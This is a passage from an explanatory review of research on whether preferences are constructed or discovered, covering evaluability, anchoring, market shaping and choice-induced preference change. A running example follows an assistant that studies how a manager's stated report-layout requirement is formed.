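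Hsee also made the effect disappear. He asked 202 students to price two CD players, one with 0.003% sound distortion and room for 5 discs, the other with 0.01% distortion and room for 20. Students who saw both would pay $228 for the clearer player and $204 for the larger one. Those who saw only one would pay $212 for the clearer player or $256 for the larger one. He then told other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Among these students, those who saw only one player would also pay more for the clearer one, $222 compared with $177 for the larger one.

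This supports Hsee's explanation, but it makes the result look less like construction. The students presumably wanted clear sound all along but didn't know how to interpret distortion ratings. Once they learned, by comparison or by being told, they applied a preference they already had. Under the counterfactual test, this is closer to learning a fact than to forming a new preference in response to the question. But someone still has to choose which range to mention, and that choice can affect people's judgments. Hsee and colleagues point out that two exam scores 20 points apart will seem further apart to someone who hears that scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who hears 400 to 800, and each range could be accurate for a different group of applicants.

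Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026) argue in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* that naming a price makes people recall outside standards, such as what similar goods cost in shops. This would explain why the surrounding options affect stated prices less than they affect choices.

Comparing options side by side can correct a judgment or distort it. In another of Hsee's scenarios, one vendor puts 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup and a rival puts 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup. Judged alone, the smaller serving seems more generous because it overflows its cup. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk to the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, covered a replication of three such scenarios with 403 participants. People who judged one option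 at a time again favoured the lesser one in all three, by 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 originally. Comparing the servings corrects a mistake about quantity, but a shopper who compares two televisions may pay extra for a difference in picture she will never notice at home.

### The manager and the two layouts

Hsee and colleagues note that people who see options one after another may remember the earlier one and compare, but both reports the manager read had the same layout, so she had no other layout to compare it with. She could tell whether a report was complete and free of errors by reading it on its own. To judge how far down the page the risks should come, she would have needed some idea of what was normal or possible, just as she would to judge the number of entries in a dictionary.

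Now suppose the assistant shows her two versions of the second report side by side. One mentions the late supplier in its second line and the other in its last paragraph. The position of the risks now matters to her, and she says, "put the risks first". If she had always wanted to hear about trouble early, the requirement expresses a latent preference. She needed the comparison to learn how much the layout affects how early she hears about it.

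But the assistant also chose which two versions to show her, and if they had differed in where they put the budget, she would have noticed that instead. A side-by-side comparison can also exaggerate the difference. She reads one report a week, with no other version beside it, and may never mind the extra minute it takes to reach the last paragraph. The assistant could test this by sending her the new layout for a month, then going back to the old one without comment and seeing whether she objects.

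### Reasons that come to mind first

Evaluability concerns what a person can see in front of her. The other mechanism concerns what she can remember. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, propose that people value something by putting a series of unspoken questions to their own memory, an approach now known as query theory. It works in steps:

1. The task suggests which question to ask first. A person selling her house starts with what is good about it, and a buyer may start with what is wrong.
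2. She recalls reasons that answer that question.
3. Recalling them temporarily makes competing reasons harder to recall. Psychologists call this interference, and it is familiar to anyone who has heard their old phone number while trying to remember the new one.
4. She turns to the opposite question and finds fewer answers.
5. She values the house by the balance of the reasons she has found.

The seller and the buyer could have identical memories of the house and still arrive at different prices, even if neither lies or haggles. They may not notice that this has happened.

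Stephen Hoch's experiments in the 1980s fit this account. He asked people to list reasons to buy a product and reasons not to, and varied which list came first. Whichever list people wrote first was longer. Those who began with reasons to buy were also more likely to predict that they would buy, although everyone had written both lists. Interference should fade quickly, so Hoch also tested a delay between the lists and the prediction. After the delay, the second list had more influence than the first. This reversal is hard to explain if people have a stable preference and report it with a constant bias.

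The effects of a question can also last longer. Weber and Johnson cite studies by Vicki Morwitz and colleagues in which people who answered a single question, whether they intended to buy a personal computer, bought about a third more of them over the following months because of it. If that is right, the day-one comparison of layouts could affect the manager for months, even if she forgot making it. Some of the chapter's other evidence is now less credible, including a well-known experiment in which words about old age made students walk more slowly, a result that Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce in 2012.

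Weber and Johnson also suggest why money is an awkward scale for valuing things. Memory links goods to prices much better than prices to goods. Most people can say within a few seconds what a can of Diet Coke or a flight from Los Angeles to Chicago costs, but they struggle to name something that costs $400. In Weber and Johnson's laboratory, mug owners and buyers could say plenty about a mug but hardly ever mentioned what else they could do with the money. Someone valuing an unfamiliar thing in dollars may therefore have few reasons to name one sum over another, and a number they happen to see could influence their answer.

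### Coherent arbitrariness

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested this with an irrelevant number. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. Then the students named the most they would pay for each product. A random draw decided which of the two answers counted, and students could actually end up buying one of the products.

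The digits worked as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards itself. Students with the highest fifth of numbers offered two to three and a half times as much as students with the lowest fifth:

| Product | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth | Correlation of digits with price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 0.42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
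| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 0.42 |

Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They seemed to know which item in each pair was worth more, but not how much either was worth.

Ariely and colleagues explain this with ranges. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and her digits are 25. Her range doesn't settle whether to buy the average wine at $25, but she has to answer, and for whatever reason she says yes. That answer then becomes a precedent. If the average wine is worth at least $25, the rare one must be worth more, and she prices both accordingly. If her digits had been 08, she could have given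 equally orderly answers with much lower prices.

The other experiments mostly used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which participants could sample before valuing it. In one, 90 students said how much they would have to be paid to hear it for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Some priced the shortest noise first and some the longest:

| Length of noise | Shortest priced first | Longest priced first |
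|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The prices within each column make sense, since they rise with the length of the noise. But the prices differ between columns in every row, because each group gave a first price and then adjusted it for length. By the counterfactual test, these prices are constructed. The social security numbers affected prices here too. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those with numbers above it asked for $5.76.

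The reason why consistent answers cannot vouch for the first one fits on a line. Write a person's price for a noise of length t as

p(t) = a · h(t),

where h(t) is how much worse longer noises are and a is the level set by her first answer. The ratio of two of her prices is h(600)/h(100), and a has dropped out. An observer can check such ratios all day and find them perfectly orderly without learning whether a came from her tastes or from her social security number. In an earlier noise experiment, Ariely and colleagues found just this pattern. An anchor of 50 cents instead of 10 raised the average price from 40 cents to 60, while the ratios between the prices for different lengths stayed the same. The economist Gary Becker had made a related point in 1962, when he showed that even shoppers who buy at random within their budgets would buy less of a good when its price rises.

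The gap between groups given different anchors was no smaller after nine rounds of hearing and pricing noises. When students bid against each other in groups of six to eight, bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started with a high anchor stayed far above the others. The order of the anchors also mattered. In an experiment with three anchors, students who met 90 cents first and 10 cents last still asked for 63 cents at the end, while those who met them in the opposite order asked for 45. If students had taken the anchors as hints about what the noise was worth, the order shouldn't have mattered.

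In the experiment with longer noises, students also ranked the noise among other annoyances. On average, they placed it just behind missing a bus by a few seconds and ahead of buying spoiled milk, and neither the anchor nor the order affected that ranking. So the students had a stable sense of how unpleasant the noise was but lacked a rate for converting that unpleasantness into money. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by Ariely and colleagues, reported three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was even good or bad after trying a sample of it.

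### How large is the arbitrary part?

Other researchers had trouble getting anchors to work so well. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure in 2012 and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none at all for lotteries. Two years later Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer*, reported new evidence on the strength of the effect and gave a general reason to distrust striking first results. If a share π of the effects that scientists test for are real, a study detects a real effect with probability 1 − β, and it finds a false one with probability α, then the chance that a positive result is true is

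(1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)].

With π = 0.1, a detection rate of 0.8 and the usual α of 0.05, this comes to only 64%. One successful replication of the same quality raises it to 97%.

Researchers disagree about whether these replications failed. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected that the results of Maniadis and colleagues were entirely consistent with the original ones. Small samples make such disagreements likely. With 55 students, the correlation of 0.33 for the wines has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.55, so a replication that found only 0.15 would not contradict it.

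In *Anchoring in economics*, Maniadis pooled 53 studies of anchors and prices and found a moderate effect overall, smaller than in the early reports. Paying participants according to their answers made no visible difference. Random anchors had less influence than non-random ones, which suggests that people sometimes treat the number in a question as information about what the thing is worth. To that extent, they are drawing an inference, perhaps a wrong one, rather than forming a preference from nothing.

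The smaller estimates mean that an irrelevant number moves prices less than the keyboard figures suggest. But they don't justify the inference from consistency, because the ratio of two prices cancels *a*, whether *a* is mostly arbitrary or only slightly so.

### A building code for preferences

If people construct a value while answering, nobody can check the answer against an earlier value. Payne, Bettman and David Schkade proposed in 1999 checking how people construct it. They called for a "building code", a set of standards for how researchers should help people form a preference and which faults they should look out for. A carefully formed preference would deserve more weight than a hurried reply to a single question.

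The proposal responded to a problem with the surveys economists used to put money values on lakes and forests. The surveys asked people what they would pay to protect these places, and in one study people said they would pay about the same to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic had argued in *Valuing Environmental Resources* in 1993 that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". They recommended multi-attribute utility theory, in which people break a decision into attributes, rate each option on each attribute, decide how much each attribute matters and combine the results. This is the method that picked flat B, with an interviewer to make sure that people complete every step.

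The experiments suggest that a code could also require interviewers to state the range of any unfamiliar scale, ask for reasons both for and against, vary the order of those reasons, and keep irrelevant numbers out of the question. It could also have them ask the same question in two ways and show people where their answers conflict, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their money pump.

Good procedure cannot always produce a single answer. Two careful interviewers who break a decision into different attributes may lead the same person to different conclusions, even if both follow the code. The code also suits only part of Fischhoff's range. Someone who already knows what she wants doesn't need help constructing a preference, and an elaborate interview might talk her out of the one she has.

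An architect also influences the person. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's worry about informed consent in medicine. Doctors had begun to give patients the information and let them decide, assuming that the patients' own values would settle the matter. But if a patient forms her preference while the doctor explains the options, the doctor influences it, however neutral he tries to be. MacLean thought doctors should take on this role knowingly and avoid dominating the patient. This would take much more conversation than the usual consent form involves, and he had no simple rules for doing it.

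## Whether experience uncovers stable preferences, 1996 to 2010

Most of the experiments on reversals and anchors asked people questions they had never practised answering. Few of the participants had ever sold a gamble, and probably none had set a price on ten minutes of unpleasant noise. They may have had preferences all along but been bad at acting on them the first time. In that case the experiments mostly recorded beginners' mistakes, which practice should remove.

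Charles Plott, who had set out with David Grether in 1979 to discredit preference reversals and had ended up confirming them, turned this thought into a theory in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He called it the discovered preference hypothesis. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, quotes its central claim, that people "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice". Plott described three stages:

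1. A person meets a task for the first time. She doesn't understand it well, answers on impulse, and contradicts herself.
2. She repeats the task with something at stake and sees the results. Her choices settle down and begin to fit a single ordering.
3. She comes to expect that other people will also act rationally, and takes this into account. This stage matters mainly in markets and committees.

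On this view, contradictions at the first stage are not evidence against the preference that emerges at the second. The theory also favours requirements stated after deployment, because a user who has worked with a system for a month has had practice that she lacked before delivery.

### Dealers and the endowment effect

The best-known evidence for Plott's hypothesis comes from the economist John List, who ran experiments at sportscard shows, where collectors and professional dealers trade memorabilia. In a study published in 2003, he tested for the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more because they own them. He gave each of 74 dealers and 74 other visitors one of two pieces of memorabilia, chosen at random, then offered to swap it for the other.

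If ownership makes no difference, about half of them should swap, however popular each item is. Suppose a share q of people prefer the first item. Those who happened to receive it should swap with probability 1 − q, and those who received the second with probability q. With equal numbers in both groups, the share who swap is

½(1 − q) + ½q = ½.

About 45% of the dealers swapped, compared with about 23% of the other visitors. Visitors who traded more often in ordinary life showed a smaller endowment effect.

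People who don't get attached to their possessions may be the ones who become dealers. To check this, List later ran an experiment, starting at a show near Chicago in 2007, in which he induced some people but not others to take part in the market. The people he induced showed a weaker endowment effect afterwards, so experience does seem to reduce it.

It is less clear that the dealers had discovered anything about what they wanted. Experience may have removed an error that used to distort their taste in memorabilia, or it may have taught them a new attitude, which is to regard whatever they own as stock. Either would bring the swapping rate close to half.

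Losing money can remove preference reversals too. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews experiments that put people through a money pump every time their choices and prices disagreed. Chu and Chu found in 1990 that people quickly stopped contradicting themselves and stayed consistent when given new bets. In a 2003 experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the effect even extended to imaginary gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering their prices for the riskier bets, which fits the view that their choices had been right and their prices wrong. But someone who loses money whenever two answers disagree has a reason to make them agree even if neither is true. Loomes and colleagues also point out that hardly anyone meets a money pump in ordinary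 life, except when dealing with a confidence trickster.

### Prices as cues

The same three economists had already proposed another reason why practice might make people's answers more orderly. Their shaping hypothesis, described in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), is that people arrive at a market with vague valuations and adjust them towards the prices they see there, even when those prices contain no information about what the good is worth to them.

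Shaping can look like discovery because of how experimenters ran their markets. Many used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder gets the good and pays the second-highest bid. In the selling version, the person with the lowest asking price sells at the second-lowest asking price. Suppose five buyers would pay $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 for a mug, and five owners would sell theirs for $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8. The middle buyer offers $3 and the middle owner wants $6, a gap that economists usually attribute to the endowment effect. The auctions then show the buyers a price of $4 and the owners a price of $5. If everyone moves halfway towards the price they saw, the middle bid rises to $3.50 and the middle asking price falls to $5.50. The gap shrinks from $3 to $2, although nobody has learned anything about mugs or their own preferences.

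Changing the auction rule can make the gap between bids and asking prices grow. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler reported in 2001 that in ten-person auctions for coffee mugs, bids rose and asking prices fell under the second-price rule. Under a ninth-price rule, bids fell and asking prices rose. If practice had been revealing what the mugs were worth to people, changing the rule should not have reversed these trends.

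Loomes and colleagues tested the two hypotheses against each other using lottery auctions in which the middle bid set the price. In these auctions, shaping pulls high bids down and low bids up but leaves the middle bid unchanged, so it can't close a gap between buyers and sellers. The gap shrank anyway, which suggests that people were correcting real errors. But their bids also moved towards the prices they had seen, so the results partly supported both hypotheses.

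The 2007 experiment used similar controls to study preference reversals. The gap between buying and selling prices again shrank with repetition, but reversals did not become rarer. This casts doubt on Cox and Grether's earlier finding that markets reduce reversals, because sellers' asking prices in their auctions also followed the prices of previous rounds. Valuations of $ bets can shift further than valuations of P bets, so shaping alone could have lowered the prices of the $ bets and removed some reversals. List's evidence on dealers is also mixed, since in 2002 he had found that professionals in the sportscard market still made "more is less" errors of the kind Hsee found with ice cream.

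### How a market could correct a mistake

A market can teach people about their own values only when their mistakes cost them something. Loomes and colleagues call this market discipline. Let v be what a mug is worth to a woman, b her bid and p the price that everyone in a buying auction faces. Two kinds of mistake hurt her:

- If b > p > v, she buys the mug for more than it is worth to her, and should bid less next time.
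- If v > p > b, she misses a bargain, and should bid more.

Suppose the mug is worth $3 to her and she bids $8. If the price is $2, she gets a bargain, and if it is $10, she rightly doesn't buy. She will learn that $8 was too much only if the price falls between $3 and $8. After enough rounds, nobody makes a mistake that costs them anything, and the price reflects what the mug is truly worth to whoever is on the margin between buying and not buying, but everyone else can go on bidding the wrong amount indefinitely.

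So even if Plott is right that people have preferences to discover, a market could produce sensible prices without most of its participants discovering theirs. That may not matter to economists who study prices, but it is a serious limitation for someone trying to find out what one particular person wants.

### Thirty-two markets for a nasty drink

A person's bids should stabilize under either hypothesis, so Tufano compared markets. He randomly assigned 200 University of East Anglia students to 32 small markets in which they could earn money by drinking vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a soft drink. Everyone first drank a 30 ml sample so they knew what they were pricing. Each student said whether they would drink another 60 ml at each of thirty prices, from a penny to £3. The middle valuation set the price, and everyone with a lower valuation drank the mixture and received that price. Each market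 ran for six rounds.

Squeamish and hardy students were spread across the markets by chance. If they were discovering how much they disliked the drink, the average valuation should have been about the same in every market. If the markets were shaping their valuations, each market should have converged on its own figure, depending on which students were in it.

| Variation in students' valuations | Round 1 | Round 6 |
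|---|---|---|
| Between markets (sum of squares) | 26.3 | 78.3 |
| Within markets (sum of squares) | 127.8 | 59.9 |
| Share explained by which market a student was in | 17% | 57% |

In the first round, the market a student was in accounted for 17% of the variation, about what chance would produce with 32 groups of this size. By the sixth round, it accounted for more than half. Errors that shrink with practice could explain why students in the same market came to agree with each other, but not why the differences between markets grew.

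This is strong evidence that the students' final valuations came partly from the market, though the price may not have been the cause. The experimenters wrote all the valuations on a blackboard before picking the middle one, so students may have been conforming to each other. Tufano also tried to make valuations differ between markets by first asking students whether they would repeat the experience for 5p, 25p or £1.25. These anchors had no significant effect, unlike those in the coherent arbitrariness experiments.

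Tufano also fitted a simple equation for shaping, in which a person's valuation b moves a fraction θ of the way to the last price p:

b(t) = b(t−1) + θ · [p(t−1) − b(t−1)].

He estimated θ at 0.77, meaning that students closed about three quarters of the distance in each round. This estimate is weaker evidence than the table. Someone whose answers varied at random around a fixed value would also tend to follow a high answer with a lower one, and that would register in the equation as movement towards the price.

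*Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) describes a later experiment that removed market discipline, the pressure to correct costly mistakes. Some of the 204 participants repeatedly sold lotteries at very high prices, while others faced prices so low that they never sold. Neither group made costly mistakes, yet their valuations still followed the prices. When the experimenters exposed these participants to market discipline, the effect sometimes weakened but did not disappear, and in some circumstances further experience strengthened it.

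Isoni and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea that preferences are completely malleable, and think their results are compatible with underlying preferences of some form. An experiment that List and Shogren published in 1999 supports this view. People bid for sandwiches with different risks of food poisoning, and their bids followed earlier prices only slightly, and not at all when they had fuller information about the food. People may rely on a price mainly when they have little other information.

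### Practice without a market

Preferences also become steadier when people practise alone, so prices cannot be the whole explanation. Hoeffler and Ariely had 84 students choose between annoying sounds that differed in loudness, length and the number of points each sound earned. The points counted towards the students' pay. The students first did 20 warm-up trials, in which one group only read descriptions of the sounds and a second also heard the sounds. A third group chose between pairs in which one sound was plainly better, and a fourth faced trade-offs, such as a louder sound for more points.

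All the students then made 45 choices between pairs of new sounds, heard each sound they picked, and rated all ten. A choice counted as a violation if it went against the student's final ratings. Among students who had only listened during the warm-up, violations fell from 35% of choices in the first nine trials to 21% in the last nine. Violations fell significantly in every group except the one that had practised on hard trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely take this exception to mean that hard choices had already settled those students' preferences. They may be right, but the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of violations.

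Students who had practised on easy choices reported much stronger preferences than those who had practised on hard ones, although their choices were, if anything, less consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely suspect that the easy warm-up made the trade-offs seem simpler than they were. Similarly, a user whose first weeks with a system required no difficult decisions might state a requirement with great confidence because she had never had to give anything up for it.

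In another of their studies, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three of six microwave ovens, and then rated all six. As they went on, they chose faster and became surer of how much price, capacity and power mattered to them. The share of choices that contradicted their own ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Random picks would have contradicted the ratings about two thirds of the time, so the students started out only slightly better than chance and were still far from consistent at the end.

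### Why stability cannot decide the question

In both studies, a student's choices were judged against her own final ratings. Her violations would fall whether she gradually uncovered a ranking she had always had or made one up in the first few trials and kept to it.

The two possibilities look just as similar in a market. Suppose that a person's true value is v and that practice moves her answers a fraction λ of the way towards it each time:

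b(t) = b(t−1) + λ · [v − b(t−1)].

This is Tufano's equation with v in place of the price. If the price stays fairly steady, her answers approach a fixed number under either equation, quickly at first and then more slowly. A series such as £1.00, £1.50, £1.75, £1.88 fits both equations, so we can tell that her answers are approaching £2, but not whether £2 is her own value or the price on the blackboard.

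So the fact that a requirement has lasted does not show that it existed at the start. If the manager has asked for the risks first in every weekly report for a year, she now has a stable preference, and her assistant can rely on it. But her own history, however long, cannot show whether she had that preference on the first day. That would take a comparison between similar managers, like Tufano's comparison between markets.

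### The medium pillow

Itamar Simonson defended the view that preferences already exist, without relying on markets or practice. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2007), he attributed much of the evidence for constructed preferences to the difficulty of judging attributes without a comparison, which Hsee had studied. That difficulty doesn't show whether people want anything in particular. He also thought that some of the best-known demonstrations used unusual tasks.

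Simonson then proposed that people are receptive to some features and combinations of features and not others, including ones that nobody has made yet. These inherent preferences have the most influence when comparisons and other cues are less prominent, especially when people experience the thing itself. For example, Simonson had been content with how he slept before he came across his pillow.

Simonson's account comes closer than any other academic work to the latent reading of "I'll know it when I see it". It suggests that a user's enthusiasm for a new feature may reflect something that was true of her before the feature existed. It also implies that what she requests after using the system is more trustworthy than what she requested before. Before she uses it, she can only compare descriptions, and her answers depend heavily on which ones she sees. Once she is using it, she relies less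 on comparison because she can judge the system directly.

Preferences can change with use. Kivetz and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, which found that people favour products with many features before they use them, but care more about ease of use afterwards. Kivetz and colleagues suggest that the preferences people form during or after use may be more stable. Those preferences could also be new. A person who has spent an hour struggling with a product's menus might have discovered that she always wanted simplicity, or she might have begun to want it during that hour.

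The theory is also hard to refute. A researcher can explain why people love or ignore a new product by saying that they had or lacked a dormant preference for it. To avoid this circular reasoning, the researcher would have to measure something about people before the product arrives and use it to predict who will like it. Kivetz and colleagues recommend looking for such measures and suggest studying the decisions of children too young to speak, before much social learning has taken place.

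### The replies and the rejoinder

James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that researchers on construction had never denied that preferences can be stable, and that stability is compatible with construction. A shopper who chooses afresh every week from the same shelf, using the same rule, will buy the same coffee each time without needing a stored preference for it. Kivetz and colleagues, who were far more sympathetic to Simonson, conceded that what looks like a stable preference may be one that people construct repeatedly in the same surroundings.

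Bettman, Luce and Payne also argued that construction can affect how much people enjoy a thing as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. This matters more for Simonson, because he relied on experience to reduce the influence of context. A drinker may enjoy a wine more because she believes it is expensive, and someone trying a new feature may enjoy it more because a colleague praised it. Bettman, Luce and Payne also found the word "inherent" unclear and preferred to study the conditions under which preferences become stable. That is a sensible research programme, but it doesn't address Simonson's question of where the stable preferences come from.

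Kivetz and colleagues had a better argument for his view. Many of the effects that show people constructing preferences, such as the decoy effect, would not occur if people had no preferences to begin with. Suppose a shopper is torn between a cheap laptop and a fast one, and the shop adds a third that is slightly slower than the fast one and costs more. Shoppers then tend to choose the fast laptop, because it is clearly better than the new one. The shop has influenced how they trade speed against money, but the decoy works only because they already prefer more speed and a lower price.

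They also thought that influence could run in the other direction over time, with temporary effects of context changing how a person's more lasting preferences develop. A preference that a shop or a system prompted years ago may now affect every choice she makes. If so, the same preference may be "constructed" at first and "inherent" later. A researcher who questioned her today would find a stable preference that existed before the question, and would be right to call it latent with respect to that question, even though an earlier encounter had helped to create it.

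Simonson kept the concept in his rejoinder, *Regarding Inherent Preferences*, and then looked for genetic evidence. In a study published in 2011, he and Aner Sela compared identical twins with fraternal twins. If identical twins make more similar choices, genes probably contribute to those choices, and a taste that is partly genetic can't have come entirely from the way a question was put. They found signs of heritability in people's liking for chocolate, jazz and hybrid cars, among other things. Hybrid cars are too recent for anyone to have inherited a preference for them specifically, so the twins must share something more general that inclines them towards such a car once it exists. That is close to what Simonson had proposed, and closer still to the broad dispositions that Kivetz and colleagues favoured. But the tendency to pick the middle option from a set also appeared to be heritable.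 This tendency is a classic context effect, and which option it leads someone to pick depends on the other options available.

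## Whether making a choice changes later preferences, 1956 to 2026

People may come to like something more because they have chosen it. When the manager asks for the risks first, she also commits to a layout, so her preference for it could grow after she states it. If it does, a check a month later would show a firm preference that her request had partly created.

The idea that making a choice changes later preferences goes back to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs clash with what they have done, and they adjust the beliefs to fit. Someone who takes a toaster instead of a radio has given up everything she liked about the radio. She can ease her discomfort by deciding that the toaster is better than she had thought, or that the radio is worse.

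### Brehm's free-choice experiment

Festinger's student Jack Brehm tested the theory on 225 women at the University of Minnesota and reported the results in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). The women thought they were taking part in market research. Each woman rated eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, from 1 to 8. As payment, she could choose between two of them, and the experimenter boxed up her choice and put it with her belongings. Then she rated all eight again.

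Some women chose between two articles with similar ratings, and others between two rated two or three points apart. The theory predicts more discomfort, and so more change, after a close choice. Among women who read nothing further about the two articles, the gap between the chosen and the rejected one widened by 0.92 points after a close choice and by 0.62 after an easier one, a difference that could be chance. Among women who read short product reports about them before the second rating, the gap widened by 0.79 points after a close choice and by 0.11 after an easier one. Women who received an article as a gift instead of choosing one rated it no higher afterwards. All these figures include Brehm's correction for the ordinary drift of ratings.

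Brehm left out 48 women who had chosen the article they rated lower. He noted that their ratings had, if anything, also moved in favour of what they chose, so leaving them out could not explain the results. Psychologists used his procedure for the next half century and regularly found the same pattern.

### How ratings can spread apart when no preference changes

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that Brehm's procedure would produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences changed. People rate things imperfectly because they hurry, misjudge the scale or overlook a feature. A choice therefore adds information about what someone wanted all along, and a second rating will tend to agree with the choice.

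Suppose that 100 women all rate a radio one point above a lamp, but 75 of them actually like the radio two points more and the other 25 like the lamp two points more. Each woman then chooses the item she really prefers and rates both accurately the second time.

| | 75 women who prefer the radio | 25 women who prefer the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Radio's lead in the first rating | 1 | 1 |
| Article chosen | Radio | Lamp |
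| Radio's lead in the second rating | 2 | −2 |
| Movement towards the chosen article | 1 | 3 |

The average movement towards the chosen article is (75 × 1 + 25 × 3) / 100 = 1.5 points, although every woman's preference stayed the same. This spread appears only when the experimenter sorts the women by what they chose. Across all the women, the radio's average lead is one point both times.

More generally, let d be the average lead of the first-rated favourite, c the share of people who choose it, and g its average lead in their second ratings. If preferences are stable and rating errors average out, the expected spread is

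2c(g − d).

People who choose the favourite contribute c(g − d). The others contribute the same amount, because the two groups' movements must cancel in the overall average. The spread is positive whenever choices carry any information about preferences.

Excluding the women who choose the lower-rated article doesn't solve the problem. The remaining 75 women still move by one point, while a gift group containing both kinds of women would not move on average. The 25 excluded women would have moved furthest towards their choice, so Brehm's remark about the women he left out is what we should expect if the spread is an artifact.

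The same mistake can affect experiments without ratings. In 2007, Egan, Santos and Bloom had four-year-olds choose between two items, A and B, that they had seemed to like equally. The children then chose between B, the item they had rejected, and C, a third item they had seemed to like just as much. They took B only 37% of the time, which looked as if rejecting B had made them like it less. But a child who picks A over B probably ranks the items ABC, ACB or CAB, and B ranks above C in only one of those orders. If the children's preferences didn't change, we should expect them to take B about a third of the time, not half.

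Chen and Risen then separated the two explanations by changing when people chose. Students ranked fifteen art prints twice. They also chose one of the two prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, either before the second ranking or after it. The spread is the number of places the chosen print rose plus the number the rejected one fell.

| | Chose between the rankings | Chose after both rankings |
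|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (80 students) | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Study 2 (100 students) | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

The changes in the right-hand column cannot be effects of choosing, because the choice had not yet happened. In the first study, students who would later choose their ninth print had already moved it 3.36 places relative to the seventh, while those who would choose their seventh had moved it only 1.14 places the other way. Choosing might explain only the difference between the columns. That difference was small enough to be chance in the first study and borderline significant in the second (p = 0.06), in which students knew they would receive the print they chose. So the objection discredited most of the evidence for Brehm's effect but left open whether the effect exists.

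### Designs that avoid the artifact

Comparing early and late choices is one solution. Another is to give people a choice that their preferences cannot guide. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, then asked them to pick one. The screen actually showed only nonsense symbols. Afterwards, participants rated the destination they believed they had picked higher than before, but did not rate the other lower. Holden objected in 2013 that picking between things you cannot see is hardly a choice.

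Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that had avoided the artifact in some way. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence of publication bias. If the scores follow a bell curve, this effect would put the average person who had made a choice ahead of about two thirds of a comparison group.

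*Does Choice Change Preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), a large experiment from the same year, found that choosing a lottery did not make people favour it later. The experiment used lotteries with money prizes, paid people according to their decisions, and randomized their first choices without deceiving them. Its result limits the effect but does not overturn the findings of the 43 studies. A lottery's prizes and odds are fully stated, so people may have little to reinterpret after choosing one. A report layout or a holiday leaves more room for reinterpretation.

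### Defending a choice one did not make

A third solution is to make people believe they chose something they had rejected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used hidden duplicate cards to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

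Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% counting suspicions they mentioned afterwards. They noticed no more often when the two faces looked less alike. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and certain as those of real ones. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Some people justified their choice by features that only the face they had rejected had. Others described the face they had originally picked, for instance by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so the original choice had left some trace.

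The later study, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), tested whether misleading people about which face they chose affects their next real choice. Forty participants did the same task, explained some of their choices, and rated the faces. Then they chose again from every pair, with no swaps. They picked the same face as before in 93.3% of the pairs where they had received their real choice, but in only 56.6% of the pairs where the faces had been swapped the first time. When they rated the faces one at a time at the end, they also gave rejected faces higher ratings if they had been led to believe they had chosen them.

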